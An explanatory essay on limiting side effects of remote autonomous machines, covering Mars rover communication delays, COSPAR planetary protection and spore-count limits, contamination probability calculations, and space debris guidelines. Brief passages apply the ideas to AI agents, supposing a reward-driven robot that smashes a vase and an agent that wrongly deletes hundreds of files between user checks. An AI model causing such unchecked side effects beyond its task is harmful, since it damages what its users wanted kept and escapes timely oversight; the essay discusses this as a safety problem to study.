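# How Law and Engineering Limit the Damage Done by Autonomous Systems in Remote Environments

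## Why limits are set before a remote machine starts work

An autonomous system in a remote environment is a machine that does at least part of its work where no person can watch it or step in quickly. Examples include Mars rovers, satellites and robots on the deep seabed. Each can cause side effects, which are changes that are not part of its task. A lander may carry living bacteria to Mars, a dead satellite may explode and scatter fragments, and a mining vehicle may bury seabed animals under the mud it stirs up. A factory supervisor who sees a side effect beginning can press a stop button, but a stop command to a remote machine takes effect late or not at all. Governments, space agencies and engineers therefore set limits before the machine starts and check afterwards whether it stayed within them.

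Most of the limits set before a remote machine starts work come from four bodies of rules: planetary protection, space debris mitigation, deep-sea mining permits and environmental impact assessment. Their methods are also relevant to AI agents, software that chooses the many steps it takes toward a goal, because people now let these agents work for long stretches without checking each step.

### The gap in contact

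A radio signal takes between 4 and 22 minutes to travel one way between Earth and Mars, as the rover driver Vandi Verma explains in NASA's podcast episode *How to Drive a Mars Rover* (2022). Because of this delay, drivers can't steer a rover in real time. They write the commands for a whole Martian day, run them through a simulation, send them, and learn what happened from the pictures the rover sends back. For about two weeks every two years, when the Sun blocks the path between the planets, NASA sends its rovers no new instructions.

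Low bandwidth makes it hard to supervise an underwater vehicle remotely. Radio waves fade within metres and light within about a hundred metres, so a vehicle without a cable has to send its data as sound. *Underwater acoustic communications* (Li, Chitre and Stojanovic, 2025) puts the capacity of such a link at a few kilobits per second over 10 kilometres. At three kilobits per second, a one-megabyte photograph takes about 44 minutes to arrive. The operator can follow the vehicle's depth and battery charge but can see very little of what it is doing to the seabed. A cable removes the bandwidth problem, but it can weigh tons and restricts how the vehicle moves.

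A satellite in low orbit is much closer, but the Earth blocks its direct link to the ground for most of each orbit. It circles the planet in about 100 minutes and is generally within reach of its ground stations for 10 of them, according to ESA's *Downlink delay* (2015). Operators can get more contact time by routing signals through a relay satellite, which NASA describes as the alternative to direct links for small spacecraft.

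What these gaps cost is a matter of multiplication. If a machine does damage at a steady rate *r*, and a time *T* passes between the start of the damage and the moment a stop command takes effect, the total damage is

*D* = *r* × *T*.

The gap *T* consists of the wait until the next contact, the time the data take to arrive, the time people need to notice the trouble and decide what to do, and the time the command takes to travel back. Even if someone on Earth watched a Mars rover continuously and decided instantly, *T* would be twice the one-way signal time, or 8 to 44 minutes. On 10 December 2025 the Perseverance rover drove 246 metres in two and a half hours, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), a report from JPL, the NASA laboratory that operates the rover. At that speed, about 1.6 metres a minute, wheels cutting through ground that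 ought to stay untouched would cut another 13 to 72 metres before a stop command reached the rover. Since nobody watches live, the rover would realistically finish the drive first.

The same calculation applies to a satellite in orbit. If a fault begins just as the satellite passes out of contact, it runs for 90 minutes before anyone can respond. Faults that begin at random moments run for about 40 minutes on average, but a designer who wants to guarantee a limit has to plan for 90 minutes.

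Verma describes how the rover Opportunity drove into soft sand at a place the team later called Purgatory. Its wheels kept turning for about 50 metres of a 90-metre drive while the rover stayed where it was and dug itself deeper. The only harm was to the mission, and it was mild, since the rover backed out and worked for almost ten more years. No one on Earth could have stopped the digging while it went on, but it could continue only until the wheels had turned the 90 metres that the drivers had written into the script.

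Engineers responded by shortening *T*. With visual odometry, the rover photographs the ground, drives a short way and takes a second picture. If a rock that should now be behind the rover is still in front of it, the wheels are slipping. Because the rover can check this without waiting for a person, the gap shrinks from a day's drive to the interval between two pictures. A slower machine would lower *r* instead. Where neither remedy is available, the remaining option is to cap the total beforehand, as the length of the script did at Purgatory.

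ECSS (2024), the body that writes common standards for European space projects, has drafted a rule that people on the ground must never need to react in less than a set number of hours, which each mission must specify in advance. Deep-space craft must be able to continue normal operations without contact for 10 days plus the longest period in which the Sun blocks the signal. With a two-week blockage, that is about 24 days.

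The formula assumes that damage builds up steadily, but some of the worst side effects are sudden or spread by themselves. An exploding fuel tank does all its harm at once, and bacteria that reach a place where they can grow keep multiplying after the lander has shut down. Even an instant stop command would not help in either case. Delay is therefore only part of the reason for setting limits early. For these harms, the limit has to apply to the chance that they start, which engineers can reduce mostly before launch.

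### Degrees of autonomy

How much anyone can check beforehand depends on what chooses the machine's actions. Under remote control, a person chooses each action during the work. With scripted commands, people choose all the actions in advance and the machine carries them out in order. With rule-based onboard decisions, some actions depend on what happens during the work, but engineers specify in advance how the machine should respond to certain events, as with the wheel-slip check on the Mars rovers. With learned or AI-directed behaviour, training on large amounts of data shapes what the machine does, and engineers have not written out each response.

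ECSS grades spacecraft autonomy on a similar scale. At E1, controllers on the ground operate the spacecraft in real time. At E2, it carries out operations that were planned on the ground and stored on board. At E3, it responds to events. At E4, it receives a goal and replans its work to reach it. E4 autonomy can involve learned behaviour but does not require it, because a planning program can work entirely by rules that its engineers wrote and can read.

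How a remote machine's actions are chosen affects how thoroughly a reviewer can check them before approving a mission. If the machine follows a script, the reviewer can simulate it line by line. A set of rules is harder to check because several may apply at once, but the reviewer can still list the conditions and responses. A trained model contains no such list. The reviewer can test it on a sample of situations, or set limits on the machine that hold whatever the model outputs, such as a fuel supply that runs out or an area the machine has no means of entering.

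Nearly all the machines that the four regimes have governed so far work by remote control, scripts or rules. The December 2025 drives on Mars come closest to an exception. JPL had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, study orbital images and terrain slope data and then plan a route with waypoints, the places where the rover takes up a new set of instructions. Human planners had done that job for 28 years. Before the commands were sent to Mars, engineers ran them through a virtual copy of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, which are readings of a spacecraft's condition. The AI did its work on Earth, and the rover received a plan that people had already tested. JPL's managers hope to put such systems on board rovers and helicopters. If a model made new plans on Mars, engineers could not test each one before it was carried out.

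### Four regimes and their legal force

Limits on remote machines come in three legal forms. A treaty binds the states that join it. Soft law is a set of agreed rules that bind no one until a state or agency writes them into licences, contracts or statutes. A licence condition binds the operator directly, because the licensing authority can refuse or withdraw the licence. Often a treaty sets a broad duty, experts turn it into numerical limits as soft law, and a national authority makes those limits compulsory through licence conditions.

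Planetary protection guards the scientific search for life elsewhere against contamination from Earth, and Earth against whatever returning spacecraft might bring back. COSPAR, the international Committee on Space Research, points out that it does not protect other worlds for their own sake. Article IX of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty requires states to avoid "harmful contamination" but gives no figure, and another article makes them responsible for supervising private operators. The figures come from a policy that COSPAR (2026) describes as a "voluntary and non-legally binding standard". National or international authorities then certify that each mission complies. No instrument can measure harm to a future search for life, so the policy uses a measurable proxy, which for Mars missions is a count of bacterial spores.

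Space debris mitigation protects the orbits that satellites use most, mainly the region up to 2,000 kilometres and a belt around the geostationary orbit at about 36,000 kilometres. Thirteen space agencies write the main guidelines by consensus in the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee. The guidelines are not legally binding, and operators "are encouraged" to apply them (IADC, 2025). National regulators can be stricter. The international guidelines allow a satellite in low orbit 25 years after its mission to come down, while the US Federal Communications Commission allows the satellites it licenses five, according to Orbital Radar's *Space Debris Mitigation Guidelines*. A company that will not accept the five-year limit risks its licence.

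Deep-sea mining is governed most directly by a treaty, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which came into force in 1994. The Convention declares the seabed beyond national waters the common heritage of humankind. It also set up the International Seabed Authority, which must protect the marine environment there from the harmful effects of mining. The Authority's rules bind an operator through a contract, which serves as a licence. The Authority has issued regulations for exploration, but those for commercial mining were still under negotiation in July 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *2nd Part of the 31st Annual Session of the International Seabed Authority* (2026). By then 46 countries had called for a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

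Environmental impact assessment is a procedure that requires a developer to predict what a project will do to its surroundings before an authority decides whether to approve it. The authority weighs that prediction in its decision. Most of the rules are national statutes, and a permit can turn the promises made in an assessment into binding conditions. The procedure also applies on the international seabed, where the need for a baseline, the state against which change is measured, has caused practical difficulty. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the chair of the Seabed Authority's expert commission reported in July 2026 that many exploration contractors needed to explain better how their studies would supply baseline data and support future assessments.

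### The box and the vase

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem using an imagined robot whose designer rewards it for moving a box across a room. If a vase of water stands in its path, the robot will probably knock it over, because the reward includes no penalty for doing so. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the room also contains electrical sockets, walls and other things, and nobody can list every way to damage them. A reward that covers one aspect of the world implicitly gives all the others no value, so the robot may do a great deal of damage for a tiny gain in speed.

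The designer wants the robot to do its task while keeping its side effects within a stated limit. Amodei and colleagues suggested, among other things, giving the robot a limited "budget" of impact, but noted that it is hard to choose the baseline against which impact is measured. If the robot must keep a room as it was at the start, it has a reason to resist every change, including those that people make. Comparing the room with what it would have been had the robot done nothing is more sensible, but "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for a robot that is halfway across the room carrying a heavy box. The result also depends on how the room is described, since a spinning fan can count as constantly changing or as constant, depending on what is recorded. Later researchers turned these ideas into penalty formulas. Seabed biologists face a similar baseline problem, because animal populations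 rise and fall even without mining.

The robot in the example shares a building with its owners. An AI agent that works on computers can also be out of contact with its user, because it works quickly and the user isn't always watching. The same calculation applies. If an agent wrongly deletes one file a second and its user checks every ten minutes, it can delete 600 files between checks.

Suppose a machine must move a box without damaging anything else in the room, including a vase. The instruction "Do not disturb the room" would not protect these objects because it is too vague to check. A specification is a written statement of what a machine may and may not do, in terms that someone can check, such as "No object except the box may end up more than a centimetre from where it stood." This specification uses the room's original arrangement as the baseline and displacement as a proxy for damage.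 It is a poor proxy, since a vase that cracks without moving would pass. Still, anyone with photographs from before and after could carry out an audit, a check by someone other than the operator of whether the machine met the specification. On Mars or the deep seabed, the operator's own machine may well have taken the only photographs, so an auditor would have to rely on the operator's evidence.

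Two questions therefore apply to any mechanism for limiting what a distant machine does: can the limit be written so that a measurement would settle whether the machine kept to it, and can someone other than the operator check that it did?

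## Contamination budgets for spacecraft

COSPAR allows each space mission a contamination budget, a total amount or probability of harm, and the mission's team has to show before launch that the spacecraft will stay within it. For a Mars lander, the budget is a number of bacterial spores, which a laboratory can estimate by growing them in a dish. For a mission to an icy moon, it is the probability of contamination over a thousand years. No one can observe that probability, so an auditor has to check it very differently from a spore count. Both budgets come from the policy that COSPAR approved in November 2025 and published in January 2026.

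### Five categories of mission

Scientific advisers first place each mission in one of five categories, based on its destination and what it will do there. They ask how much the destination could reveal about the origin of life, and whether organisms from Earth could survive and multiply there. They consider an orbiter a smaller risk than a lander because an orbiter touches the surface only if something goes wrong.

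| Category | Missions | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body of no direct interest for the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Almost none |
| II | Any mission to a body of interest where contamination is only a remote possibility, such as Venus, the Moon, comets and the giant planets | A short plan and reports; for lunar landers, a list of certain organic materials |
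| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and, by default, of icy worlds | A limit on the chance of impact or contamination; assembly in a cleanroom; a list of organic materials |
| IV | Landers on Mars and, by default, on icy worlds | The same kinds of control, plus counts of microbes and, where necessary, sterilisation of some parts and shields to keep them clean |
| V | Missions that bring samples back to Earth or the Moon | The controls for the outbound flight; for "restricted" returns, also containment of the samples |

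Some of these controls apply to the flight path. The rocket stage that pushes a spacecraft towards Mars follows nearly the same course and carries microbes. Engineers therefore aim slightly to one side of the planet and have the spacecraft correct its course later, a practice known as trajectory biasing. COSPAR's limit on the chance of any part of the launch vehicle hitting Mars is 1 in 10,000 over 50 years.

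The rules are most absolute in Category V, which protects Earth. Samples from Mars always count as restricted. For asteroids, comets and icy worlds, the mission team answers six questions, such as whether liquid water was never present and whether similar material already reaches Earth in meteorites. If the team can confidently answer "yes" to any of them, the sample does not need containment. *The COSPAR planetary protection policy for missions to Icy Worlds* (Doran, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) proposed treating every sample from an icy world as restricted, but the 2026 policy applies the six questions instead. If a restricted sample's containment appears to have failed during the flight home and sterilisation is impossible, the spacecraft should not return to Earth. The team accepts that possible loss before launch, when it has not yet spent years collecting the sample.

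### Spore limits and special regions on Mars

Mars missions have to protect the planet from contamination for 50 years after launch. COSPAR calls this the period of biological exploration, when keeping a world in its native state matters most because scientists are still making their first searches for life. A Mars orbiter's team can comply either by showing that the chance of any part of the spacecraft hitting the planet is at most 1% in the first 20 years and at most 5% in the following 30, or by making the orbiter as clean as a lander.

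An ordinary lander, in Category IVa, may carry no more than 500,000 bacterial spores in total, including those trapped between joined parts and inside materials such as paint and glue. Its exposed and joined surfaces together may carry no more than 300,000 of these, with an average of no more than 300 per square metre. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) reports that NASA has written the 500,000 limit into its own standard for its missions, which makes COSPAR's voluntary figure a requirement for NASA's engineers.

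Two kinds of lander have a far lower limit of 30 spores on their surfaces. Category IVb covers landers that look for living organisms, where an organism carried from Earth could produce a false discovery. Category IVc covers landers that enter a special region, an area where organisms from Earth would be likely to replicate. COSPAR counts an area as a special region if it has a temperature of at least −28°C and a water activity of at least 0.5 at the same time. Water activity measures how much of the water in a material is available to living cells, and pure water has a value of 1. Both thresholds include a safety margin below the limits biologists have reported for life on Earth.

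A special region is off limits to any machine that meets only the ordinary limits. A rover may drive or drill into one if the whole lander meets the limit of 30, or if the parts that touch the region meet it and are kept clean until they arrive. A lander might also create a special region, for instance by warming ice beneath it, and COSPAR asks for a separate evaluation of such cases.

The team verifies the 30-spore limit, the strictest number in the Mars rules, by calculation rather than by counting the spores. It first reduces the measured number on the surfaces to 300,000, then applies a treatment, usually heat, that reduces the number of living organisms at least 10,000-fold. The calculation relies on the earlier count and the known strength of the treatment, so an auditor who wants to check the result has to trust earlier experiments on how many microbes the treatment kills.

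### What the spore test counts

The test behind these limits has hardly changed since the 1970s. It runs as follows.

1. Before engineers close off a surface for the last time, a technician rubs it with a swab or wipe, a step that *Bayesian Framework for Bioburden Density Estimation in Planetary Protection* describes.
2. The laboratory heats the sample to 80°C for 15 minutes. This kills most growing cells but spares spores, the dormant and heavily protected form that some bacteria take in hard conditions.
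3. Technicians put the survivors on tryptic soy agar, a nutrient gel, and keep them at 32°C for 72 hours.
4. They count the colonies that appear and treat each one as a single spore.
5. The team converts the counts into spores per square metre, multiplies by the area of each part and adds up the parts.

Spores are a proxy for all the life on board. COSPAR explains that engineers on NASA's Viking programme chose them because they survive harsh environments and resist sterilisation by dry heat. A treatment that kills the spores should kill most other organisms.

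However, this proxy systematically misses some microbes. The test detects bacteria that breathe oxygen, feed on organic matter and grow at moderate temperatures. It does not detect organisms that withstand vacuum and radiation but die at 80°C, or spores that do not grow on this particular gel. The microbes best suited to a cold world without oxygen are among those it is least likely to find. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions* (2012), a study by scientific advisers to the US government, noted that biologists have cultured fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe found in nature. It concluded that the standard count almost certainly understates the living microbes on a spacecraft by a factor of at least 100. That factor is rough, and much less certain than the conclusion that the count is too low, because the 1% refers to kinds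 of microbe rather than individual cells, and the mix of microbes in a cleanroom differs from the mix in soil or seawater.

This gap may matter less than it seems for a Mars lander, because the limit works as a standard of cleanliness, and a spacecraft with few spores by this test is probably cleaner overall than one with many. The gap becomes serious when a team uses the spore count as the starting number in a probability calculation.

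### From Viking to Perseverance

Engineers went furthest in sterilizing the Viking landers of the 1970s. They sealed each spacecraft in a barrier against microbes and heated the entire assembly to more than 111°C for 35 hours. Olsson-Francis, Sephton and colleagues recount that Viking's findings suggested Mars was less hospitable than scientists had believed, and that COSPAR then introduced spore limits for planets like Mars. Until then, the guiding figure had been a 1 in 10,000 probability of contamination. The present spore limits derive from that probability, but teams no longer have to calculate it.

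Engineers on Mars 2020, the mission that carried the Perseverance rover, cleaned the hardware part by part. *Mars 2020 Mission Planetary Protection Implementation and Lessons Learned* (Cooper, Shirey and colleagues, 2022) describes how the structure of the heat shield spent 48 hours at 177°C or more while its glue cured. The team could claim a millionfold reduction in microbes for this heating, the most the rules allow. The parachute spent five hours at 125°C. For the descent stage, which lowered the rover to the ground, the team heated the cables, wiped surfaces with alcohol and then sampled them. For the cruise stage, which only carried the other parts through space, engineers relied on the heat of its fall through the Martian atmosphere to kill microbes.

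According to NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the team's budget allowed fewer than 500,000 spores on the whole spacecraft, with no more than 300,000 of these on the parts meant to land and 41,000 on the rover itself. Cooper and colleagues also describe a threshold colony count for each sampling session, above which any team member should raise an alarm. Engineers could then clean a part again while they could still reach it.

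*Planetary Protection Implementation and Verification Approach for the Mars 2020 Mission* reports a final estimate of 373,000 spores for the whole spacecraft and 38,600 for the landed hardware, leaving margins of 25% and 87%. The campaign used more than 16,000 biological samples. Mars 2020 took 14,144 swabs and wipes, compared with 4,755 for Curiosity, the previous large rover. Fewer than half of the 14,144 came from hardware that counted towards the budget.

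These totals look more exact than they are. Most samples from a clean spacecraft produce no colonies, but zero colonies on a few swabs does not prove zero spores on the whole surface. When every sample in a group produced no colonies, the Mars 2020 team therefore scored the group as if it had found one spore. If the swabs had covered a hundredth of the group's surface, that one assumed spore would add a hundred to the total. Cooper and colleagues call the practice conservative but recommend a better statistical method, because it raises the estimate most for small groups of samples. Some surfaces were also too sensitive to touch after their final cleaning. For the painted exterior of the carousel that holds the drill bits, the team sampled small test plates instead.

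An outside auditor could have repeated much of this work before launch by swabbing the same surfaces and culturing the new samples. The spore limit works as a control because COSPAR applies it before launch, while people can still reach the rover to test it.

### Icy worlds and the burden of proof

The largest change in the 2026 policy concerns icy worlds, which COSPAR defines as nearly round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. It lists 27 known or suspected examples, including Pluto and Jupiter's moon Europa. Under the older rules, only Europa and Saturn's moon Enceladus automatically received strict treatment. Ganymede, Titan and several others were in a conditional version of Category II that mission teams often found unclear.

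COSPAR's policy now places missions to all icy worlds in strict categories by default, with Category III for flybys and orbiters and Category IV for landers. To qualify for the less strict Category II, a team must show that there is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of any component of its spacecraft reaching an environment warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. Its analysis must cover the chance of hitting the target or another sensitive body nearby, the worst plausible impact, and the ways the ice might carry debris downwards. The change does not affect missions already on their way or at an advanced stage of development.

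A default of this kind puts the burden of proof on the applicant. If nobody knows how quickly a moon's ice carries material downwards, the strict category applies until the applicant shows that the process is slow enough. Some building projects on Earth similarly need a full environmental assessment unless the developer can show otherwise. Applicants can meet this burden. COSPAR cites work on Ganymede which found that debris would need at least 7,000 years to reach warm enough ice, seven times the protected period. COSPAR expects the default to be very hard to overturn for Europa and Enceladus, where water may lie close to the surface.

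The change also replaced liquid water with temperature as the trigger for concern. Some brines stay liquid below −40°C, but so little of their water is available to cells that no known organism from Earth could live in them. Under the old trigger, a team might have had to protect a place where nothing could grow. The old trigger could also be too lax, because relatively warm ice on Earth supports a well-documented ecosystem (COSPAR, 2024). No known Earth organism replicates below −28°C, and scientists can estimate the temperature inside an ice shell more easily than they can find every pocket of brine.

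The protected period for icy worlds is 1,000 years from the start of the 21st century. The National Research Council used the same period in 2012 and called its choice arbitrary. It thought a hundred years was too short, because each mission takes decades, and ten thousand years was impossible to justify. The council also found no recorded reason for the limit of 1 in 10,000, which COSPAR had adopted by 1964. It kept the limit because the number was conservative and missions had shown they could meet it.

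A limit for each mission caps the total risk only if the number of missions is also limited. One mission per decade for 1,000 years makes 100 missions, and if each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contaminating the target, the chance that at least one does is about 1%. With ten missions a year, that chance would be about 63%, even if every mission kept to its limit. For cases without a specific rule, COSPAR uses a 1 in 1,000 chance that a planetary body becomes contaminated during the whole period. If that figure covers all missions together, ten missions at 1 in 10,000 would reach it.

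### Multiplying probabilities

A Category III mission to an icy world has to show that its chance of putting a living organism into an environment warmer than −28°C is below 1 in 10,000. The traditional way of doing so goes back to papers that Carl Sagan and Sidney Coleman published in the 1960s. Pedersen, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Forward Contamination Risk for bio-ISRU Microorganisms*, give the Coleman-Sagan calculation in this form:

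*P*(contamination) = *N* × *R* × *P*(surface) × *P*(impact) × *P*(release) × *P*(growth).

Here *N* is the number of organisms at launch and *R* is the fraction that sterilisation leaves alive. The remaining terms are the chances that an organism reaches the surface, that the spacecraft hits the body, that the organism escapes into the environment, and that it grows there. Teams choose somewhat different factors for different missions but always multiply a starting number by a series of fractions.

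Suppose a spacecraft bound for an icy moon carries 100,000 organisms. A tenth of them survive the cruise through space, which leaves 10,000. One in a thousand of those survives the radiation around the planet, which leaves 10. The spacecraft has a 0.01 chance of hitting the moon, and debris from such an impact has a 0.0001 chance of reaching liquid water within the protected period. The calculation is

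100,000 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.00001.

The result is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. If one factor is wrong by a hundred, the result can rise to 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. This happens if a tenth of the organisms survive the radiation instead of a thousandth. It also happens if the spacecraft carries 10 million organisms instead of 100,000, an error of the size that the National Research Council attributes to the spore test. A mission can therefore pass or fail because of a single input that nobody knows to within a factor of a hundred.

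The council's second objection was that the calculation treated the two survival rates as independent. Multiplying them is correct only if an organism's chance of surviving one hazard is unrelated to its chance of surviving the other. But organisms that withstand the vacuum and radiation of the cruise are likely to be hardier, so they also have better odds near the planet. In the extreme case, every organism able to survive the planet's radiation also survives the cruise. The cruise then removes only organisms that would have died anyway, and 100 survivors arrive instead of 10. The result rises to 0.0001, which is no longer below the limit. In a worked example from 2000 for Europa, these two factors alone reduced the estimate by between a millionfold and a hundred-billionfold, so overlap between them could change the result greatly.

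Dependence can also make the result too high. If the spacecraft misses the moon, none of its organisms arrive, and if it strikes a spot where ice sinks to the ocean, most of the survivors may go down together. In the illustrative case, the chance that the spacecraft hits the moon and its debris reaches water is 0.01 × 0.0001, or 1 in a million. The chance of contamination can't be higher than that, however many organisms are on board. The formula's result of 1 in 100,000 is the average number of organisms delivered per mission rather than the chance of contamination. The formula errs in both directions, and the final number doesn't show which error is larger.

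Teams can also lower the estimated probability of contamination by multiplying in more factors below one. NASA's Juno mission to Jupiter met the limit only after its analysts added a factor for the chance that microbes would survive a high-speed crash into Europa. That factor was reasonable and came from computer simulations, but any applicant whose estimate exceeds the limit has an incentive to look for another factor to add.

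### Yes-or-no questions and why probabilities stayed

The National Research Council recommended against multiplying the factors together unless scientists knew each factor's value and variation and could show that the factors were independent. It proposed seven yes-or-no questions instead. Four ask, respectively, whether the destination lacks liquid water, an essential chemical element, physical conditions that life can tolerate, and a source of chemical energy. Another asks whether the spacecraft's chance of touching a habitable environment within 1,000 years is below 1 in 10,000. The other two ask whether the destination lacks the complex nutrients that damaged microbes would need, and whether five hours at 60°C would kill everything on board that could grow there.

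If any answer is "yes", the mission needs only routine cleaning and monitoring, plus the mild heating if the "yes" is to the last question. If no answer is "yes", the entire spacecraft must spend 30 hours above 110°C, much as Viking did. Because each question is judged separately, a bad guess about one cannot multiply a bad guess about another. An auditor can also see exactly which scientific claim the decision depends on.

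A drawback of the scheme is that a small change in the evidence on one question can move a mission from hardly any treatment to sterilisation of every part. The council also kept the old limit of 1 in 10,000 in the question about contact with habitable environments, so that question still depends on a probability. Seven years later, *Biological Contamination Prevention for Outer Solar System Moons of Astrobiological Interest* (Rettberg, Antunes and colleagues, 2019) still listed the questions as an alternative suggestion, and COSPAR's requirement for Europa and Enceladus was still a probability.

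NASA's Europa Clipper mission shows why engineers found probabilities hard to give up. The mission had to keep the chance of introducing a single living microbe into liquid water below 1 in 10,000, and its team responded with a probability calculation. McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues (2021), in *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary*, calculated that sterilisation alone would have to reduce the microbes on board by a factor of ten trillion. Most electronics and optics cannot survive such treatment, or would become so unreliable that it would defeat its purpose, because a spacecraft that breaks down near Jupiter can no longer steer clear of the moons. Using a probability lets the team count a reliable engine or a safer route as protection alongside heat and alcohol, whereas a rule that only required heating would not count either of them.

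McCoy and colleagues modeled the whole chain of events, including breakdowns, impacts, the death of microbes on the way and the rate at which Europa's surface renews itself. They designed the model to account for how these events depend on one another. The team argued that an accidental impact on a patch of ice that would renew itself before the year 3000 was unlikely enough, without trying to show that the hardware would be sterile if it hit Europa. Engineers still cleaned the spacecraft, which was estimated to carry fewer than 350,000 spores at launch, according to the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Biological Cleanliness* page.

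ESA's JUICE spacecraft, now on its way to Jupiter, will fly past Europa twice in July 2032. *The Jupiter ICy moons Explorer (JUICE) Mission* (Witasse, Sarri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team chose a simpler method to avoid lengthy analyses, considering only the chance of hitting Europa. In effect, the team treated any impact as contamination and made no allowance for microbes that die on the way. It added the risk of a collision around the time of the flybys, for example after a fault has shut down most of the spacecraft's activities, to the risk that a dead spacecraft drifts into Europa over the next 1,000 years. The total was below 1 in 10,000. JUICE will end its mission by crashing into Ganymede, which the rules permit because the chance of contaminating water beneath that moon's thick ice is far below the limit.

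JUICE's calculation yields a probability, but it avoids most of what the National Research Council had criticised. It needs no spore count or survival rates. It depends on orbital mechanics and spacecraft reliability, which engineers understand far better than the biology of unknown microbes. COSPAR's new test for moving an icy world into Category II is similar, since it depends on where the spacecraft's components might end up rather than on what is living on them. A team using this approach must meet the whole limit through navigation and reliability.

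### Arguments in place of fixed rules

Over the decades, planetary protection has moved from prescribing what engineers must do towards setting an objective and letting each team argue that it has met it. Viking's heat treatment had a set temperature and duration. The spore limits set a required result but let teams choose their cleaning methods. For icy worlds, COSPAR sets only the acceptable probability of contamination and prescribes no format for the calculation. It suggests risk models or assurance cases (structured arguments that link a claim to its evidence) and recommends that operators give their authorities "a reasoned argument" that they will meet or have met the objectives.

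The freedom to argue a case instead of following a fixed rule is useful, because a rule written for Mars landers in the 1970s would have made Europa Clipper nearly impossible to build. It also shifts work to the auditor. An auditor can check a heating rule with a temperature log and a spore count with fresh swabs, but checking an argued case takes people who understand orbital mechanics, equipment failures, ice geology and microbiology well enough to notice a bad assumption. Such people are scarce, and many of them work for the agencies that fly the missions. A mission's outcome won't show whether its risk estimate was right either, since a mission with a true risk of 1 in 100 would almost always turn out the same way as one with a risk of 1 in 10,000.

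To make teams' arguments visible, COSPAR asks them to share their plan before launch, their procedures and calculations within six months after launch, and a final account within a year of the mission's end. The reports should include the statistical uncertainty of the spore estimate, and COSPAR publishes them in an open repository. These are only recommendations, however, and a team may keep its detailed documents private. COSPAR also cannot stop a launch. Under the Outer Space Treaty, states have that power, but their supervision did not prevent the Israeli lander Beresheet from carrying tardigrades, which are microscopic animals, to the Moon in 2019.

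Pedersen and colleagues work for Pioneer Labs, a Californian organisation that engineers bacteria for use on Mars, where microbes might one day make building materials or food. Sending a tank of living bacteria would defeat the purpose of a 500,000-spore limit, so they propose measuring the chance of growth instead of counting spores. They starved about 250 billion cells of one strain for 69 days and kept about 20 trillion others for 56 days in a solution with very little available water. None of the cultures showed any growth. From these results they calculated, with 95% confidence, that the chance of growth per cell was below 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ without food and below 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ without enough water.

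They then multiplied the two figures, because bacteria spilled on Mars would face hunger and dryness at once, and obtained 1.8 × 10⁻²⁴. A mission could then release 5.6 × 10¹⁹ cells, or about 560 cubic metres of dense culture, and stay within the limit of 1 in 10,000. No laboratory could test the product directly, since the test would need more than a trillion trillion cells. Multiplying is valid only if hunger and dryness stop growth independently. Pedersen and colleagues defend this assumption with studies of other combined stresses, which found either no interaction or a stronger effect than multiplication predicts. They also calculate that a 1,000-litre tank would stay within the limit even if the true chance of growth were about 560 times the product. Their analysis leaves out extremely thin films of water on Mars, which might be much less dry than the solution they tested. An auditor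 who rejected the assumption of independence could use only the lower of the two figures, which would permit about 670 million cells, or less than a hundredth of a millilitre of the same culture.

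## Limits on space debris

Radars and telescopes on the ground can follow a dead satellite for as long as it stays in orbit, so anyone with the tracking data can check whether the operator cleared it away after the mission. This makes a debris limit easier to check than a limit on the probability that a spacecraft will contaminate an icy moon, which nobody can observe. The main difficulty with debris limits is that most of them apply to one satellite at a time, but the danger depends on how many objects are in orbit.

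Space debris consists of human-made objects in orbit that no longer serve a purpose, from spent rocket stages to loose bolts. These objects move at several kilometres a second, so a collision can shatter both objects and send out fragments that hit others. Donald Kessler suggested in 1978 that such collisions could set off a chain reaction and make spaceflight too hazardous, as ESA (2026) recounts in its annual space environment report.

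The Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee (IADC) published its first debris guidelines in 2002, and the UN General Assembly endorsed a set based on them in 2007. The committee added a target success rate for disposal only in 2020, and target values for break-ups and re-entry risk in 2021. The U.S. Government (2019) sets similar limits in its standard practices, which federal agencies follow as far as mission needs and costs allow.

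| What the limit covers | IADC guidelines, 2025 | US standard practices, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Debris released on purpose | None if possible, otherwise as little as possible | Less than 100 object-years per spacecraft or rocket stage |
| Accidental explosion during the mission | Below 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Collision with an object of 10 cm or more | No figure | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Time in low orbit after the mission | At most 25 years | At most 25 years |
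| Chance that disposal succeeds | At least 90%, with a goal of 99% | At least 90%, with a goal of 99% |
| Expected casualties per re-entry | At most 1 in 10,000 | Below 1 in 10,000 |

### The reasoning behind the figures

The US limits a mission's deliberate releases to 100 object-years, where one object-year is one object spending one year in low orbit. The mission's team lists every object larger than 5 millimetres that it plans to release, estimates how long each will stay in low orbit, and adds up the times. A satellite that releases 40 bolts that each take two years to fall uses 80 object-years. The total is a proxy for collision risk, which rises with both the number of objects and the time they spend in orbit. But it ignores size, so a bolt counts as much as a metre-wide lens cover, which is far more likely to hit something. The IADC also wants designers to keep the area of released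 objects small, but it sets no numerical limit.

The IADC based its explosion limit on experience, finding that satellites and rocket stages were exploding too often to keep debris limited and that each one's chance of exploding had to fall below 1 in 1,000 to make a noticeable difference. Engineers estimate this chance by listing the ways tanks, batteries and other parts could fail. One satellite's history can't confirm such a small probability, but engineers can test the estimate against the record of a mass-produced design. If a company has flown 5,000 satellites of one type and 50 have exploded, the true chance is almost certainly well above 1 in 1,000.

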